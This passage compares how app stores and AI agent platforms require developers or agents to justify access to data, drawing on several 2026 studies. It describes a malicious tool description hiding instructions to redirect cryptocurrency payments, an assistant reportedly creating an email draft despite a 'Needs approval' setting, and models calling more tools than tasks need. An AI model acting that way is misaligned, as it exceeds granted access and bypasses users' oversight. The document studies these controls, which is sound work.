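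Google's advertising figures show the difficulty. The Hacker News reports that Google blocked or removed 5.1 billion ads in 2024 and 8.3 billion in 2025, while the number of advertiser accounts it suspended fell from 39.2 million to 24.9 million. The problem seems to have grown if measured by ads, but shrunk if measured by suspended accounts. Google was using its AI model Gemini to detect bad ads, so part of the rise may reflect better detection.

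Google's annual total of apps it stopped from getting excessive access can include mistaken refusals. Google refused Nextcloud's update because it considered the requested access excessive, but later reversed the decision. If the total included that refusal, Google would have to subtract it for the figure to be right. The total might also miss apps that collect the list of installed apps by another method.

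The contacts rule is well suited to the kind of before-and-after study that was missing for the SMS rule, because Google has announced the date in advance and the picker gives researchers a specific alternative to test. They could examine a random sample of apps before 27 January 2027, whether or not the developers had submitted a declaration, and follow the same apps for a year afterwards. Apps that still target older versions of Android could serve as an imperfect comparison group, because some developers may stay on an older version to avoid the rule.

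## Fixed lists of allowed reasons and banned permissions, 2022 to 2026

Google's declarations only work if a reviewer can tell a good reason from a bad one. Two other rules depend much less on this judgment. Apple makes developers choose a reason from a fixed list before they use certain iPhone functions, and Google Play bans personal-loan apps from requesting eight permissions, whatever their reasons. Both rules should be easier to enforce because a computer can check whether a developer has entered a reason code or requested a banned permission.

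### Apple's required reasons

Apple's rule is meant to stop fingerprinting, which is recognising a phone by combining facts that reveal little alone, such as its free disk space and the time since its last restart. Companies can then follow the phone's owner from app to app. Apple forbids fingerprinting even if the user has agreed to tracking.

In July 2023, MacRumors' *Apple Developers Required to Justify Use of Some APIs* reported that Apple would first warn developers who gave no reason for using certain functions, and later reject their apps. According to Apple's *Describing use of required reason API*, rejections began on 1 May 2024. SecurityWeek lists the five groups of functions the rule covers: file timestamps, the time the phone started up, free disk space, active keyboards and user defaults (where apps store preferences).

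The developer puts the reasons in a privacy manifest, a file inside the app. Unlike an Android manifest, it doesn't request permissions. Apple's *Privacy manifest files* describes the file's four entries, which state whether the app tracks users, which internet domains it uses for tracking, what data it collects, and which of the listed functions it uses and why. If the user hasn't allowed tracking, the phone blocks connections to the tracking domains in the file. But a developer can avoid the block by leaving a domain out of the file.

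A library that uses one of the listed functions needs its own privacy manifest, even if the app has one. Android's manifest doesn't separate libraries from the app in this way. The codes are mainly for Apple and its automated checks, whereas the older purpose strings were for users.

### One function and its three codes

Apple accepts three reasons for reading the time the phone started up. The table paraphrases Apple's wording, which Mysk's *Does Apple’s Required Reason API Thwart Device Fingerprinting?* (2024) reproduces.

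| Code | Permitted use | What the app may send off the phone |
|---|---|---|
| 35F9.1 | Timing events in the app, or running timers | Only the time between those events |
| 8FFB.1 | Working out the exact time of an event in the app | Only the time of the event |
| 3D61.1 | Adding the start-up time to an optional bug report that displays it | The start-up time, if the user chooses to send the report |

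A game that times its levels would use the first code. It is allowed to send its server a player's time of 94 seconds, but not the fact that the phone has been on for twelve days.

Each code therefore limits what the app may do with the data, and an outsider can check whether the app complies by recording what it sends. A free-text reason such as "to improve performance" would be much harder to check.

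In the first days after the deadline, Mysk ran this test on Facebook, Google Chrome, Instagram, Spotify and Threads. All five sent the phone's uptime, the time since its last restart, off the device. Four had declared only 35F9.1, and Spotify had also declared 8FFB.1. Neither code allows an app to send the uptime itself.

Apple had accepted all five apps in the test with codes that didn't match their behaviour. Mysk concluded that Apple had no way of enforcing what developers declared, and that the rule gave "a false sense of privacy". The test covered only five well-known apps and one function, so it doesn't show how common false codes are. It also doesn't show what the companies did with the uptime, so it doesn't prove that they were fingerprinting anyone.

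Apple may have applied even the check for missing codes inconsistently at first. In the forum thread *Describing use of required reason API - current status*, a developer reported that after the deadline Apple had accepted a test version with no privacy manifest. Someone replied by pointing to other developers whose apps Apple was rejecting.

No larger study seems to have compared reason codes with what apps do. The closest evidence concerns other entries in the privacy manifest. For *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) examined 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. They built a device that operated each app automatically for 20 minutes while they recorded the app's network traffic.

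Only 84 of the 324 apps contained a privacy manifest. The others weren't necessarily breaking the rule, since some may have used none of the listed functions or not been updated since May 2024. All 84 gave reason codes, which Apple checks for at upload, but only 30 listed any types of data they collected. Xiong and colleagues suggest that most developers treat the file as an "API-compliance checkbox".

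In 41 of the 84 apps, the privacy manifest contradicted or left out something the researchers observed. For example, 23 apps declared that they did no tracking but sent data to known tracking domains. Apple reproduced the study's findings, which also covered privacy policies and App Store labels. NowSecure (2025), which tests app security, claims that almost all the iPhone apps it tested lacked privacy manifests required for their libraries.

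### Reasons that come with the tools

Some developers choose their codes only because their tools require them. Microsoft's *Apple privacy manifest* lists three codes that every iPhone app built with .NET MAUI, a Microsoft toolkit, must declare because the toolkit calls the functions. Documentation for the programming language Kotlin also lists the codes developers should enter if they use a particular toolkit. These codes may be accurate, but they don't show why a particular app needs the data. Truecaller's ready-made answers under the SMS rule had the same drawback.

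A fixed list of allowed reasons can also fail to match how programmers use a function. In the forum thread *"Required Reason" API*, a developer discussed the standard function `stat()`, which Apple lists because it reveals when a file was last changed. The developer warned that this would cause problems because other common functions call `stat()` for purposes unrelated to timestamps. Developers can ask Apple to approve a new reason, but they have to wait for it to agree.

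A code may also become outdated when the app changes. Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should*, studied Apple's privacy labels, which developers also fill in from fixed choices. Most developers appeared to set them once and leave them. Developers might treat reason codes the same way, although the study didn't cover them.

### Why Google banned permissions for loan apps

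Loan apps offer small sums quickly to people who may have no formal credit history. Some lenders have used the data on borrowers' phones to force them to repay. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) reproduces a threat to send a picture of a borrower's mother to "everyone", and a message telling another borrower's contacts that he was a criminal on the run. It also cites reports of suicides among users in India, Pakistan and the Philippines. The contacts who received such messages had not agreed to any of this and may never have installed the app.

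The borrowers' own consent was also a weak safeguard. The paper cites interviews in Kenya in which people said they had granted permissions despite misgivings because they needed the money. Requiring a written justification might not have stopped the lenders either. Many of their privacy policies describe collecting contacts and messages as a way to assess creditworthiness, which a reviewer could find plausible.

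Google therefore banned all personal-loan apps from requesting access to contacts, precise location, phone numbers, the list of installed apps, photos, videos or shared storage. The policy covers one-off consumer loans but excludes mortgages and revolving credit. In seven countries, lenders must also send Google proof that they have a licence or meet local rules.

### How the researchers tested the ban

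Akanji and colleagues checked loan apps against both Google's ban and national rules. They used the public registries of approved lenders in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines, and left out India and Thailand because neither had such a registry in July 2025. Kenya's registry listed only companies, so the researchers searched for the companies' apps by hand. They downloaded the approved apps from Google Play. For apps that regulators had delisted, they found copies in archives and on other download sites.

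Google's policy names the banned permissions, but national rules describe the banned data in legal language. Two Android security experts first translated the rules into permissions by hand, which took several hours per country. The researchers then gave the same texts to three language models and asked them to identify the banned data, separate outright bans from those that depend on consent, and name the matching permissions. GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 covered all the banned data the experts had found, while Grok 3 missed some. The researchers combined the first two models' output into the final lists after experts had checked it.

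Some of the translations are debatable. The paper summarises Kenya's rule as a ban on "contact access for debt collection", but its test counted every Kenyan app that requested access to contacts, whatever the purpose. For several countries, the paper also treated a ban on reading the contact list as a ban on GET_ACCOUNTS, which lists the accounts on a phone. That permission was the only reason six apps counted as breaking national rules but not Google's. Indonesia allows access to any data with the user's consent, so no Indonesian app could fail the national test.

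The researchers then read each app's manifest and counted the app as a violator if it requested at least one banned permission. The table gives their results for approved apps.

| Country | Approved apps | Broke Google's ban | Broke national rules | Broke both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 32 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Nigeria | 191 | 69 | 92 | 66 |
| Pakistan | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
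| Philippines | 56 | 28 | 27 | 26 |
| Total | 342 | 147 | 141 | 110 |

Of the approved apps, 43% broke Google's ban and 41% broke national rules. Delisted apps broke Google's ban only slightly more often, at 48%, although the archived copies may have been older versions.

The paper's counts vary slightly. It gives a total of 434 apps in some places and 435 in others, apparently because it counts either 92 or 93 delisted apps. One passage gives Kenya 33 approved apps, and some percentages are based on 339 approved apps instead of 342. These differences hardly affect the results.

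A larger discrepancy concerns what the researchers reported to Google. They say 147 apps broke Google's policy or national rules, but the country figures add up to 178 because 31 apps broke only national rules.

### What the apps did with the data

To find out whether apps used the banned permissions, the researchers looked more closely at 317 approved and delisted apps that requested a permission banned by Google or at least one of the countries. All 317 contained code that called sensitive functions and could connect to the internet. In 166 of them, static analysis found a possible path from sensitive data to the network. The researchers then ran those apps.

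Of the 166 apps, 148 worked on the test phone. The researchers granted each app the permissions it requested and recorded what it sent before anyone registered or applied for a loan. Of the 148 apps, 37 began sending sensitive data immediately. Most of these sent the phone's location, but six sent data such as contacts, text messages, photo details or lists of installed apps. Many apps would not work if the user denied a permission, although Google's general policy forbids developers from forcing users to grant non-critical permissions.

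More than 37 of the 148 apps could have sent such data, because the researchers couldn't complete a loan application without real identity documents. But the 148 included delisted apps, so the 37 don't show how many approved apps did this. None of the 26 Indonesian apps that broke Google's ban read contacts, call logs, messages or storage at launch. Only four of them had requested access to contacts, while 21 had requested precise location.

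### A ban that Google did not fully enforce

After the researchers reported their findings, Google removed 93 of the apps and continued to investigate others. The paper's abstract says the removed apps had over 300 million installs between them, while its introduction gives that figure for all the violating apps.

Google could have found most of these apps itself, because it has every app's manifest and a computer can compare one with a list of eight permissions in almost no time. Akanji and colleagues infer that Google relied heavily on what developers declared and on complaints. The failure was in enforcing the ban, not in judging justifications, because the ban doesn't allow any.

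But an automated check also has to identify which apps the ban covers. A lender could describe its app as a budgeting tool, and some registered lenders may offer only credit lines, which Google's definition excludes. The researchers applied the ban to every app in their sample, so a few of the 147 may not have broken it. This can hardly account for all 147, since Google itself removed 93 apps.

The study also can't show whether the ban reduced requests, or by how much, because it has no count from before the ban. Some lenders may have removed permissions because of the ban, and the 43% violation rate doesn't measure that.

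Some lenders may have switched to other data. Akanji and colleagues found 25 approved apps in Kenya and Nigeria that requested call logs, which reveal whom a borrower talks to. These requests broke national rules but complied with Google's ban on certain permissions for loan apps. The paper treats this as a gap in Google's policy, but Google's earlier restriction on call logs also covers loan apps. So these apps had either obtained an exception, perhaps for verifying accounts by phone, or broken that restriction, which Google had also failed to enforce.

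### Free text, codes and bans compared

| | Free-text justification | Reason codes | Ban by app type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to review | High, because someone has to read and judge each reason | Low to check that a code is present, higher to check that it is true | Low once the store knows the app's type |
| Room for unusual but legitimate uses | Wide, if the reviewer understands the use | Limited to the list, until the store adds a reason | None without an exception |
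| Ease of false statement | Easy, since a developer can invent a feature | Easy, since the list shows which answers pass | No reason to invent, but a developer can misstate the app's type |

Apple saves money on review only if it just checks that a code is present. Someone has to run the app and watch what it sends, as Mysk did, to find out whether 35F9.1 is true. That costs more than reading a form, but testers can automate much of it, and they know from the code what to look for. With free text, they would first have to work out what the developer had promised.

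A ban makes the most sense where the likely harm is serious and few honest apps need the access. Loan apps seem to fit. Of the 342 approved apps, 91 requested none of the permissions banned by Google or by any of the countries, so a lending app can operate without them. The study doesn't show whether those lenders turned away people with no credit history whom other lenders would have assessed using phone data.

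Suppose an honest lender wants a borrower to name a friend as guarantor. With a free-text form, the lender could explain why it wanted access to contacts, and a reviewer would have to decide whether to trust it with the whole address book. A reason code for "choosing a guarantor" would be quicker to process, but a dishonest lender could select it too. The ban keeps both lenders from reading the address book, and the honest one loses very little, because the borrower can still type the friend's number or, on Android 17, choose the friend in the contact picker.

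## How AI agents declare and justify access, 2025 to 2026

Google could ban eight permissions for loan apps because every loan app does roughly the same job. An AI agent does a different job each time someone gives it a task, so it is much harder to decide in advance what access it should have.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can by itself only produce text. A tool is a program that does something, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. The model names a tool and its inputs, the agent's software runs the tool, and the model reads the result before choosing the next step.

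Suppose a programmer asks an agent to write documentation for some code. The agent has to read the code, look up a few web pages and write one file. If the programmer then asks it to put next week's weather in a spreadsheet, the agent needs a weather service and the spreadsheet, but not the code. An app's manifest stays the same for every user until the developer publishes an update. A fixed manifest for an agent would have to list the access needed for every task anyone might give it, which is far more than any one task needs.

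The agent's instructions don't settle the question either. Many agents use "skills", written descriptions of how to do a certain kind of job. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls, depending on the task, the model and whatever else the model has read.

So far, declarations of access and the reasons for it have appeared in tool manifests, the directories where developers publish tools, and agents' requests to take a single action.

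### Manifests for tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs called MCP servers offer tools that any agent following the standard can use. MCP specifies how agents and servers exchange messages, but it doesn't enforce permissions as Android does. A server on the user's own computer usually runs with all the user's privileges, so one meant only to look up places on a map could also read their private files.

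*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each server a manifest, modelled on Android's, that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. When the server starts, the user approves the details, which for the documentation task might be one folder to read, one file to write and one website to visit. The server runs in an isolated container that blocks everything else. The manifest sets a fixed outer limit, while the user's approval covers what varies from task to task. This design still relies on users reading the approval prompts, which they often fail to do.

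Most servers have no manifest, so the researchers built a program to write them. An OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, reads a server's code and documentation and lists the capabilities the server needs, with a short reason for each. The program rejects any draft that leaves out a reason, repeats the process five times, and has a larger model, GPT-5, merge the drafts. A false reason could benefit a developer filling in a store's form but not the model, though the model may misread the code.

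To test the program, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 popular servers, 24 each. They judged 17 capabilities for each server, and the program agreed with 787 of their 816 judgements (96%).

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most servers need only a few of the 17 capabilities. Judging by the program's own manifests for 296 servers, the average is about three, so even a blank manifest would have matched the researchers' judgments roughly 80% of the time. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 manifests were entirely correct. Only one researcher judged each server, so it is also unclear how often two people would have agreed.

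Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were capabilities that the program had left out. An omission matters because the container blocks whatever the manifest doesn't list, so the server would lose access it needed, much as an app does after a false rejection. The other six mismatches would have given servers unneeded access. (The paper also reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96. Unless the researchers averaged these server by server, they imply more unneeded capabilities than missing ones, the reverse of the counts.)

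The researchers also sent generated manifests to the developers of 96 servers. About 71 never replied, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% appears to come from the 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions. One developer pointed out that his server only contacted online services and didn't need to read files. Another wanted the server to have access only to the settings it used, instead of all the settings stored on the computer.

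Both the program and the researchers worked from what each server's code did. If a server reads a whole folder when one file would be enough, both would list "read files". The test therefore shows that a model can describe a server's access fairly well, but not that it can tell whether the server needs that access.

A correct manifest also can't stop misuse of the access it allows. In one of the researchers' tests, the description of a malicious server that provided the time included hidden instructions to redirect cryptocurrency payments that the model made through a different server. The container did not prevent this, because neither server did anything its manifest didn't allow.

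### Labels and reasons in tool directories

OpenAI and Anthropic both run directories of tools for their agents and review what developers submit. Developers must label each tool by what it can do. The table applies OpenAI's definitions of its three labels to some simple examples.

| Tool | Read-only? | Destructive? | Open world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the user's own notes | Yes | No | No |
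| Search the web | Yes | No | Yes |
| Create a note | No | No | No |
| Delete a note permanently | No | Yes | No |
| Email a customer | No | Yes | Yes |

"Destructive" covers anything the user can't undo, including sending an email. "Open world" means the tool reaches beyond the user's own account or workspace.

Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, developers must submit a written justification for each label, which should explain why the label matches the tool's behaviour. For a destructive tool, the developer has to say what is irreversible, under what conditions, and what safeguards there are, such as a confirmation step. The justification can't override the label. If a server labels a tool as able to change data but the developer writes that it is "functionally read-only", the developer must correct the label and have OpenAI scan the server again.

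OpenAI also asks developers to justify a tool's hints when it rejects the tool. In the forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection in which OpenAI asked for "a clear justification for why the hint is set that way".

These justifications are quite different from the ones Google Play requires. Google asks why a backup app needs to read text messages, while OpenAI asks why the developer describes a delete tool as destructive. A developer could answer OpenAI's question fully even if the service had no need for a delete tool. OpenAI addresses need in a separate guideline, where it tells developers to request only the minimum information for the tool's task, and not the full conversation history.

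Anthropic requires similar labels and restricts how developers build their tools, but its checklist for them does not ask for a written justification. A tool may not both read and change data, even if its description explains which operations are safe, so developers have to split such a tool into separate ones. This resembles the Chrome Web Store's single-purpose rule. It also gives users a finer choice, since they can let an agent read their calendar without letting it delete appointments.

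Missing labels account for 30% of rejections from Anthropic's directory, according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*. As with Apple's reason codes, false labels are harder to detect than missing ones. Anthropic automatically scans every submission and lists it by default if it passes. Reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic selects the server for a "Verified" label.

False labels matter because the labels partly determine when the user gets a prompt. Claude can use tools labeled read-only without asking each time, but always asks before using one labeled destructive. A developer who wants fewer interruptions therefore has a reason to label a tool read-only when it isn't.

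A tool can also change after approval. OpenAI regularly checks whether a tool's description or labels have changed, and keeps the old definition in use until the new one passes automated checks. But it stores only the definition, not the code on the developer's server. If the developer changes the code but not the definition, the change takes effect immediately. Remote code in Chrome extensions raises the same problem, but with a remote MCP server, all the code is outside the reviewers' control.

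### Reasons for single actions

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. By default, Codex can edit files in the current project but can't use the network. If it needs to go beyond these limits while it works, it has to request approval.

The model also has to explain why it needs the access. *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, a change to Codex's open-source code, includes an instruction to give a "short, 1 sentence explanation" in a "justification" field. For example, Codex might write that it needs the network to install a testing library.

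Codex's sentence is the closest equivalent so far to the declaration an app store requires, because the party that wants the access gives a reason before getting it. It is also more specific, since it covers one command in one task, while a declaration covers everything an app does for all its users.

By default, the user reads the request. As in the experiments on Android prompts, Codex's explanations might make users more willing to approve requests without helping them judge those requests. But a programmer who knows the project can compare the explanation with the command beside it, which participants in those experiments could not do.

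Users can also hand the decision to a second AI agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer sees the user's messages, the tools Codex has used, their results and the exact request, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. It approves or refuses the action and gives its own reason. After a refusal, Codex receives that reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround (displacement). Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end Codex's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

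This reviewer has an advantage over Google Play's because it can compare a request with what this user asked for, whereas a store has to make one decision for everyone who might install an app. If the user asked for a spelling correction and Codex tries to upload a file, the mismatch is visible in the conversation.

OpenAI reports that with Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. The approval rate alone doesn't show how good the reviewer is, since it could be that high because nearly all the requests were reasonable or because the reviewer let bad ones through. To find out, someone would have to independently judge a sample of approvals and refusals, as with the apps that Google approved for SMS access.

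OpenAI says the reviewer did well in tests with dangerous actions, but that it can make mistakes and is not a guarantee. The reviewer only considers actions that cross the sandbox's limits, so Codex doesn't have to give a reason for reading a project file that has nothing to do with the task.

Approval decisions may be reviewed again later. OpenAI says that when its security software detects unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI system examines the logs, including the original request and the approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team.

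### Frequent prompts and hidden reviews

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 systems, nearly all from research papers, that let users set permissions for agents. They also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes.

The research systems mostly had three aims: to save users work, to define the rules precisely, and to enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement. None of the 21 achieved all three. Twelve saved users work, for instance by letting them write rules in ordinary language or predicting the rules from the task. One system, MiniScope, calculates the smallest necessary set of privileges, which is close to the minimum scope the Chrome Web Store requires. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

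Four of the five commercial agents relied at least partly on frequent prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode relied on them most, asking for approval for every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve these actions in advance. Michael and Roesner warn that people who see too many prompts tend to ignore warnings or grant too much access, as Android users did.

ChatGPT's agent mode operated a browser on a remote computer, and the researchers could not set any permissions for it. It opened Gmail without asking, although in chat mode ChatGPT needed permission to do so.

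Claude's "Needs approval" setting was misleading. The researchers applied it to a tool, but Claude created an email draft without asking them, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that an AI model sometimes decides whether approval is needed without telling the user, who can prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. They couldn't confirm this explanation because Claude's software is closed, and a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how the software works.

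Codex was clearer about AI review, which was off unless the user turned it on. Once on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't let the AI reviewer handle web searches while keeping decisions about email for themselves.

Claude Cowork works with files on the user's computer, and the researchers found no way within the app to permanently withdraw its access to folders the user had approved. A new session started without the old permissions, but an earlier session still had them when the user returned to it.

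These findings come from two researchers who used five products over a couple of weeks, and the companies may have changed the products since. They still show why a written reason may not help much. Users may stop reading the reasons if prompts come too often, and they never see a reason if an AI model makes the decision without telling them.

### Google Play's ban on autonomous use of the accessibility interface

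Android's AccessibilityService API lets an app read the screen and press buttons for the user. Screen readers use it to read text aloud to blind people. An AI agent could use it to operate almost any app on the phone, even one whose developer never built a tool for agents.

Since 28 January 2026, Google Play has prohibited apps from using the AccessibilityService API to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Google described this as a clarification of its existing rules. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* still allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, such as "If Trigger X occurs, perform Action Y". So an app may open a music player whenever the user plugs in headphones, but it may not take a request for a cheap train ticket and work out which apps to open and what to press.

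Google's reasons are that an autonomous app could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, or act without the user's knowledge. The second reason is especially relevant to Google Play's other declarations, because an agent that can operate the whole phone could read the user's texts in the messaging app without READ_SMS, or scroll through the address book without READ_CONTACTS. A developer who got this one form of access would have little need to justify the others.

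A fixed script is also easier to review than an agent that plans its own steps, because a reviewer can read the script and see what it will do on every phone. The agent's steps depend on the user's request and on what appears on the screen, so a reviewer who watches a video of it booking one train ticket learns little about what it will do next.

But the rule doesn't limit how much access an app has. A fixed script with the same access could copy every message that appears on the screen, and only Google's other policies would forbid it. Developers of permitted automation still have to submit a declaration, but they do this by ticking their purposes on a list that includes analytics and advertising. The preview of the form has no question about why a narrower method wouldn't work, although Google's policy requires developers to use one when possible.

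The rule may also be hard on some disabled people. Google lets verified accessibility tools act autonomously if this serves their core purpose of helping people with disabilities. It says a voice assistant for the general public doesn't qualify, even if it sometimes helps people with motor impairments. Someone who has difficulty tapping a screen may benefit more than most from an agent that can book a journey across three apps, but under the rule they would have to find one built mainly for disabled users.

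Developers also cannot avoid the ban by giving a good reason or adding safeguards. Google's guidance doesn't cover agents that ask the user to confirm every step, so it is unclear whether they would count as autonomous.

In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that site owners who block all automated visitors also shut out useful services, including accessibility tools. They propose that websites publish a file stating what agents may do, such as following links only after a person confirms or posting at most ten times an hour. A bank's Android app could likewise allow agents to check a balance but not to make a payment. However, the proposal depends on agents obeying the file voluntarily, and Google is also trying to stop apps that would ignore it.

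### Do agents ask for more than they need?

There is more evidence that agents' tools have too much access than that agents request too much. Bühler and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found that over-privileged MCP servers are widespread.

According to the manifests they generated for 296 popular servers, 74% of the servers needed to read files and 49% needed to write them. About a quarter therefore did not need to read files and about half did not need to write them, but any of the servers could do both if it ran on a user's computer without restrictions. The true shares that did not need this access are probably somewhat lower, because the program sometimes missed capabilities that a server needed.

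The servers got the access automatically without requesting it, so this is not quite over-requesting. Researchers could count how many apps listed READ_SMS before and after Google's rule, but they can't count requests from servers that have no manifest.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often AI agents request more access than a task needs. Codex's 99% approval rate doesn't measure this, because its reviewer mainly looks for danger, such as leaked data, stolen passwords or irreversible damage. If Codex requested access to a whole website when it needed one page, the reviewer might reasonably approve the request as harmless.

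Researchers could measure over-requests by recording what access an agent requested for a task and what it used, then repeating the task with less access to see whether the agent still succeeds. This is easier with an agent than with an app that someone has to test by hand, because an agent can repeat a task hundreds of times. But the agent may take a different route each time, so access that was enough for one attempt may be too little for the next.

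## What a justification requirement for an AI plan could contain

Codex gives a reason for one command at a time, usually when the task is already under way. A reviewer who sees only that command can't tell how much access the whole task will need. An AI system could instead write a plan that lists each proposed step and the access it needs, then wait for a decision before starting.

Such a review would suit the "open agency" model described by Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. In this model, some AI models propose a range of plans, others help people compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan step by step, within a budget and a schedule. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may stay hidden inside it. One powerful model could in principle fill all the roles, as long as the roles stay separate.

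App stores already divide the work in a similar way. The developer proposes the access, the reviewer evaluates the proposal, and the operating system allows only the access the app has received.

Separating the roles doesn't guarantee that the system is easy to correct. In a reply to *The Open Agency Model*, a reader pointed out that corporations and ant colonies also have many parts and can be very hard to redirect, so each design needs its own analysis. A model that reviews permissions may also accept the same unnecessary access that the planning model thought was reasonable.

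Nobody seems to have tested a full justification requirement for AI plans that includes an independent reviewer. The design below is therefore mostly an inference from the app stores' record, though experiments on AI agents are relevant to parts of it.

### Moving 40 clinic appointments

Suppose a doctor will be away for two days, and her clinic asks an AI assistant to move 40 appointments. The assistant can already use the appointment diary. It plans to look up the patients' email addresses, offer each patient a new time, read the replies and update the diary. It asks for access to the clinic's whole mailbox and all its contacts, and for permission to send messages.

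For each kind of access, the assistant would fill in an entry. Google already asks developers which feature needs a permission and why a narrower option, such as a system picker, isn't enough. An entry for a plan could also state how long the access will last, because a task ends, whereas an app may stay on a phone for years. Finally, it would state what the clinic loses if the reviewer refuses, so that the reviewer can weigh the harm a mistaken refusal would do.

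| | Whole mailbox | All contacts | Sending messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step that needs it | Reading patients' replies | Finding patients' email addresses | Offering new times |
| Narrower option considered | Only replies to the assistant's own messages | Only the names and email addresses of the 40 patients | Drafts that a receptionist checks and sends |
| Why that fails | It misses patients who start a new email | It doesn't fail | Each offer waits until a receptionist is free |
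| Duration | Until every patient has a new time, at most two weeks | Until the first messages have gone out | Until every patient has a new time, at most two weeks |
| Lost if refused | A receptionist reads the replies | A receptionist pastes in 40 addresses | A receptionist sends at least 40 messages |

The request for contacts is the easiest to narrow, because the assistant cannot say why 40 records would be too few. The mailbox request can be narrowed too, even though the assistant's reason for it is true. A few patients probably will start a new email, but a receptionist can forward those. That small amount of extra work is worth it to keep the assistant out of other patients' test results.

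Sending messages is the easiest to justify, but the reviewer could still limit it to the 40 patients and to messages about their appointments. A clinic that wanted a person to check every message might reasonably insist on drafts instead. As with the translation extension in the Chrome Web Store, the minimum scope depends on what the task is supposed to include.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that would require something similar. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest of what it will read, where it will write, which websites and tools it will use, and when a person must confirm an action. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the agent gets no function for reaching it. The required fields don't include a reason or a rejected alternative, but they do include rules about where data may go, which would improve the clinic's entry.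 For example, a rule could let the assistant put a patient's name in a message but not the diary's note on why the patient is coming.

These limits only work if something other than the planning model enforces them. Pirch and colleagues found that all four popular agents they examined controlled access to files at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. An entry limiting the assistant to 40 conversations would offer little protection if a misleading email could lead it to open a forty-first.

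### Whether writing a reason reduces access

In the clinic example, a reviewer cut down the requests. The assistant might also have cut them down itself while filling in the entries, much as an honest developer may notice an unneeded permission when trying to justify it on a form. The closest experiment suggests that AI models don't do this.

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) gave seven AI models 240 tasks in areas such as banking, healthcare and email, each in a precise, a moderate and a vague wording. The models could use six tools in each area. Two people had worked out the smallest set of tools that would do what the user literally asked, and the study compared the tools each model called with that set. All seven models called too many, with averages ranging from 1.18 to 2.39 tools called for each one needed.

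This comes close to measuring how often agents over-request, although the models called the tools directly instead of asking someone for access. The literal standard is also strict, since some users welcome extra help. People who judged 340 of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted, and were neutral about the rest.

The researchers then asked four of the models to justify each planned call, to remove calls the request didn't justify, or to do both. They used only the moderate and vague wordings. The privacy score in the table counts the kinds of personal data the unneeded calls exposed.

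| Instruction | Tools called per tool needed | Share of needed tools called | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 94% | 2.26 |
| Write reasons | 2.42 | 96% | 2.46 |
| Remove unjustified calls | 1.74 | 91% | 1.43 |
| Write reasons, then remove | 1.68 | 89% | 1.29 |

Writing reasons without removing any calls made the models use slightly more tools. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model treats a reason it has written as permission to use the tool. Nearly all the improvement came from removing calls, and writing reasons first added little to it. However, removing calls also made the models leave out more of the tools they needed.

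The experiment suggests that a justification form would have no effect if nobody acted on it. It doesn't show what an independent reviewer would achieve, because the same model wrote the reasons and decided what to remove.

Zhang and colleagues offer a simple model of why agents take too much. Let *c⁺* be the cost of an unneeded call and *c⁻* the cost of leaving out a needed one. An agent that minimises its expected cost calls a tool whenever the probability that the task needs it is above

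τ = *c⁺* / (*c⁺* + *c⁻*).

If leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad as requesting an unneeded one, the threshold τ is 0.1, and the agent will call a tool that has only an 11% chance of being necessary. A refusal that delays the plan raises *c⁺*, the penalty for an unneeded request, but a written reason that nobody reads barely changes it. If *c⁺* rose to a third of the penalty for a missing tool, for instance, τ would rise to 0.25. The paper presents this as an interpretation and doesn't claim that models make the calculation.

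The wording of the task had a larger effect than anything else the study measured. With precise requests, the models called almost exactly the tools they needed, but with vague ones they called 2.7 times as many. A clinic that writes "email the 40 patients booked for Thursday and Friday" should therefore have less to review than one that writes "sort out the doctor's week". Telling the models to ask the user when a request was unclear reduced the ratio of tools called to tools needed to 1.09 across all the tasks. But the models then called only 74% of the needed tools, partly because the test counted asking a question as doing nothing.

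### Four checks for the reviewer

A reviewer could put four questions to each entry.

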